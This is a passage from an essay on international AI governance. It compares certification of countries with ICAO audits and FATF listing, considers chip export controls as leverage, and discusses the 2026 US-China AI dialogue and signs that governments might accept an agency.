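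### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues combined several of these methods in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, leaving each government to supervise its own companies. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Members agree on minimum standards for supervising advanced civilian AI.
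2. Each country writes the standards into law and appoints a regulator to enforce them.
3. The organisation audits the country's laws and regulator, and certifies the country if they are good enough.
4. Members refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if AI forms part of the supply chain.
5. Members also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips and other inputs for AI.

The standards could require every certified country to apply the import and export bans, so a government that kept trading with an offender would risk losing its own certificate.

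The organisation would need far fewer inspectors than one that visited every developer, and companies could show their secrets to their own government instead of an international team. The import ban looks hardest to apply. As more factories use AI, almost any product may have AI in its supply chain, and customs officers cannot detect it by looking at the goods. Members would probably have to apply the ban first to AI services and models.

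### What aviation audits achieve

An airline can fly abroad because other countries accept the licences and safety certificates that its own government issues, provided that they meet ICAO's standards. ICAO's auditors check whether each government has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for correcting problems. If they find a serious danger and the government does not fix it in time, ICAO publishes a warning. Other countries then each decide whether to restrict flights by that country's airlines.

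In early 2015, ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers that March, ICAO published its warning in June, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December. Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's rating until April 2025. Airlines that might have been safe also suffered losses, which gave them a reason to press their government for better supervision.

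Countries with good audit results tend to have fewer accidents. They also tend to be richer, with newer aircraft and better airports, so it is hard to tell how much the audits contribute.

The Boeing 737 MAX exposed a gap in this system. Other countries largely relied on the judgement of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was among the most respected in the world. The FAA had left much of the safety work on the aircraft to Boeing. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did. An AI regulator with good laws could also rely too heavily on a dominant company, so international auditors would have to repeat some of the regulator's technical checks as well as read its rules.

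### The money-laundering lists

The FATF applies harsher pressure. Teams of officials from other countries and international bodies assess a country's laws against 40 recommendations and judge how well they work in practice. A country with serious weaknesses may go on the "grey list" while it carries out an agreed plan, and it comes off after a visit confirms its progress. In recent years, only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar have been on the "black list" of countries against which the FATF calls for much stronger measures. The FATF cannot fine anyone, so most of the punishment comes from banks and investors, for whom dealing with a listed country means more checks and more risk.

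Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. For a country with a $400 billion economy, that would be about $30 billion. The figure is uncertain, partly because listed countries often have other economic troubles. But the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries adopted laws against terrorist financing faster than others did.

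Better laws have not led to comparable success against crime. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier, though many struggled to use them effectively. The UN drugs office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of criminal money. The threat of listing can make a parliament pass better laws, but a country cannot quickly find the skilled investigators to enforce them. AI regulators would be at least as hard to recruit.

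The FATF also treats powerful countries more leniently when it decides which to list. A 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest grade for knowing who really owns its companies, but the FATF did not grey-list it. Congress passed a law on reporting company ownership in 2021, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but did not put it on either list.

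An AI agency that refused to certify the United States would have difficulty enforcing that decision, because its members would have to give up American models and chips. Certification could work fairly well on middle-sized AI powers, but the United States and China would have to want the system for their own reasons, as the United States did with ICAO and the FATF.

### Chips as leverage

Belfield and Brundage both think computing supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because they depend on so few companies. Whether controlling chips could enforce an agreement depends on how much a cheater would lose.

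Let G be what a government would gain from breaking the agreement in secret, L what it would lose if caught, and p the chance of detection. On average, cheating is not worthwhile if:

p > G / (G + L)

Weaker trade penalties require better inspections. In an invented example, a secret lead in AI is worth 10 units to a government, and the penalty for being caught is a loss of chips and trade worth 5. Inspectors then need a 67 per cent chance of catching the government to deter it from cheating. If the penalty is 20 units, a 33 per cent chance is enough. If the country can make most of its own chips and would lose only 2 units, inspectors need an 83 per cent chance.

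China may now have less to lose. Bessent said in November that the country had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, while it builds up its own chip industry. He also thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, so better chips might still tempt Beijing.

Washington's use of export controls is a bigger problem. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including those on data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. A country that loses access to the controlled technology whether or not it admits inspectors has no reason to admit them. The controls would support an agency only if Washington promised to relax some of them for countries that passed inspection.

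China has leverage too. It threatened countermeasures against the new controls, and had suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until the end of November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Each country can therefore hurt the other for breaking a deal, but also for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

### What a bargain could offer

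The United States would gain some control over the use of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, which Bessent says is already happening. It would also get evidence that China was not secretly preparing to overtake it. China could ask for better chips, a say in the rules and some assurance about American military projects. Both countries would benefit from keeping the most dangerous models away from terrorists, and neither wants a system that escapes its developer's control. Brundage thinks common minimum standards could cover such risks and ease the pressure on every competitor.

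The American lead in AI makes agreement difficult. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA). China would probably resist limits that preserved the American lead, and the United States would resist limits that let China catch up. The two countries are more likely to agree on measures that hardly affect the race, such as security against theft, tests for biological dangers and warnings of accidents.

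Rivalry alone does not rule out an agency. Röhrlich notes that the IAEA was founded during a tense phase of the Cold War. In a joint statement quoted by Wasil, Chinese and Western scientists argue that scientific and governmental cooperation helped avert nuclear war then, and that humanity needs to coordinate again.

### The American-Chinese dialogue

The two governments held their first session on AI during trade talks in New York and Washington on 20–23 September 2026. According to China's Commerce Ministry, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, which is part of the two countries' system for trade negotiations. This arrangement gives the dialogue senior leaders and regular meetings. But it also ties the dialogue to a trade truce that lasts only until 10 January 2027, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt talks about AI accidents.

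Besides the incident channel, Bessent expects the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, as he said in a speech reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November that he wanted it to cover what developers must do before releasing a system. The two ideas are close, but only a common duty to test would impose anything on companies.

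Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that some minimal safeguards would be good. Asked what these were, Trump said they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. He also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The governments set the next session for 27 November (Taiwan's United Daily News), and the two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow, though he sees some value in the talks for building confidence.

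### A small club or every country

Few countries make advanced chips or train leading models, so a small group of countries could address most of the danger and agree faster than nearly 200 states. The FATF started with the G7 and a few others, and more than 200 countries and territories have now committed to its standards. After India's 1974 nuclear test, seven exporters began the talks that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

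The drawback of a club is that its founders write the rules for everyone else. Many poorer countries still resent the suppliers' group for limiting their access to technology, and a club that controlled AI chips would probably cause the same anger. Universal membership gives more countries a voice and makes it harder to portray penalties as the work of a rich countries' cartel, but it gives more governments a chance to delay decisions. The Finnish-Norwegian appeal has attracted a fairly broad group, though it began without the United States or China.

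A club of American allies would be easier to form than one that included China, but, like Belfield's joint project, it would leave out the country whose conduct the United States most wants to check. A small group that included both the United States and China from the beginning would be more useful, even if its rules were much weaker at first. It could publish its standards, help other countries meet them, and let any country that met them buy chips and join. The FATF did something similar when it admitted Russia in 2003 and China in 2007.

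### Signs of growing consent

Joint statements cost governments very little. Several steps would be better evidence that they were prepared to accept an agency, listed here roughly from the cheapest to the most costly:

- The United States and China both require their developers to report serious incidents, and publish what would make one government warn the other.
- One of them uses the channel to report an accident by its own company before the other finds out.
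- Congress makes the outside audits in the White House accord compulsory, and gives a regulator access to the results.
- American and Chinese experts run the same safety test on the same model and compare their findings.
- Each country lets the other's inspectors, or an international team, make a trial visit to one large data centre.
- Washington relaxes a chip restriction for a country because it has passed an inspection.
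- A leading AI power accepts an outside finding against one of its own companies and makes the company stop a training run or withdraw a model.
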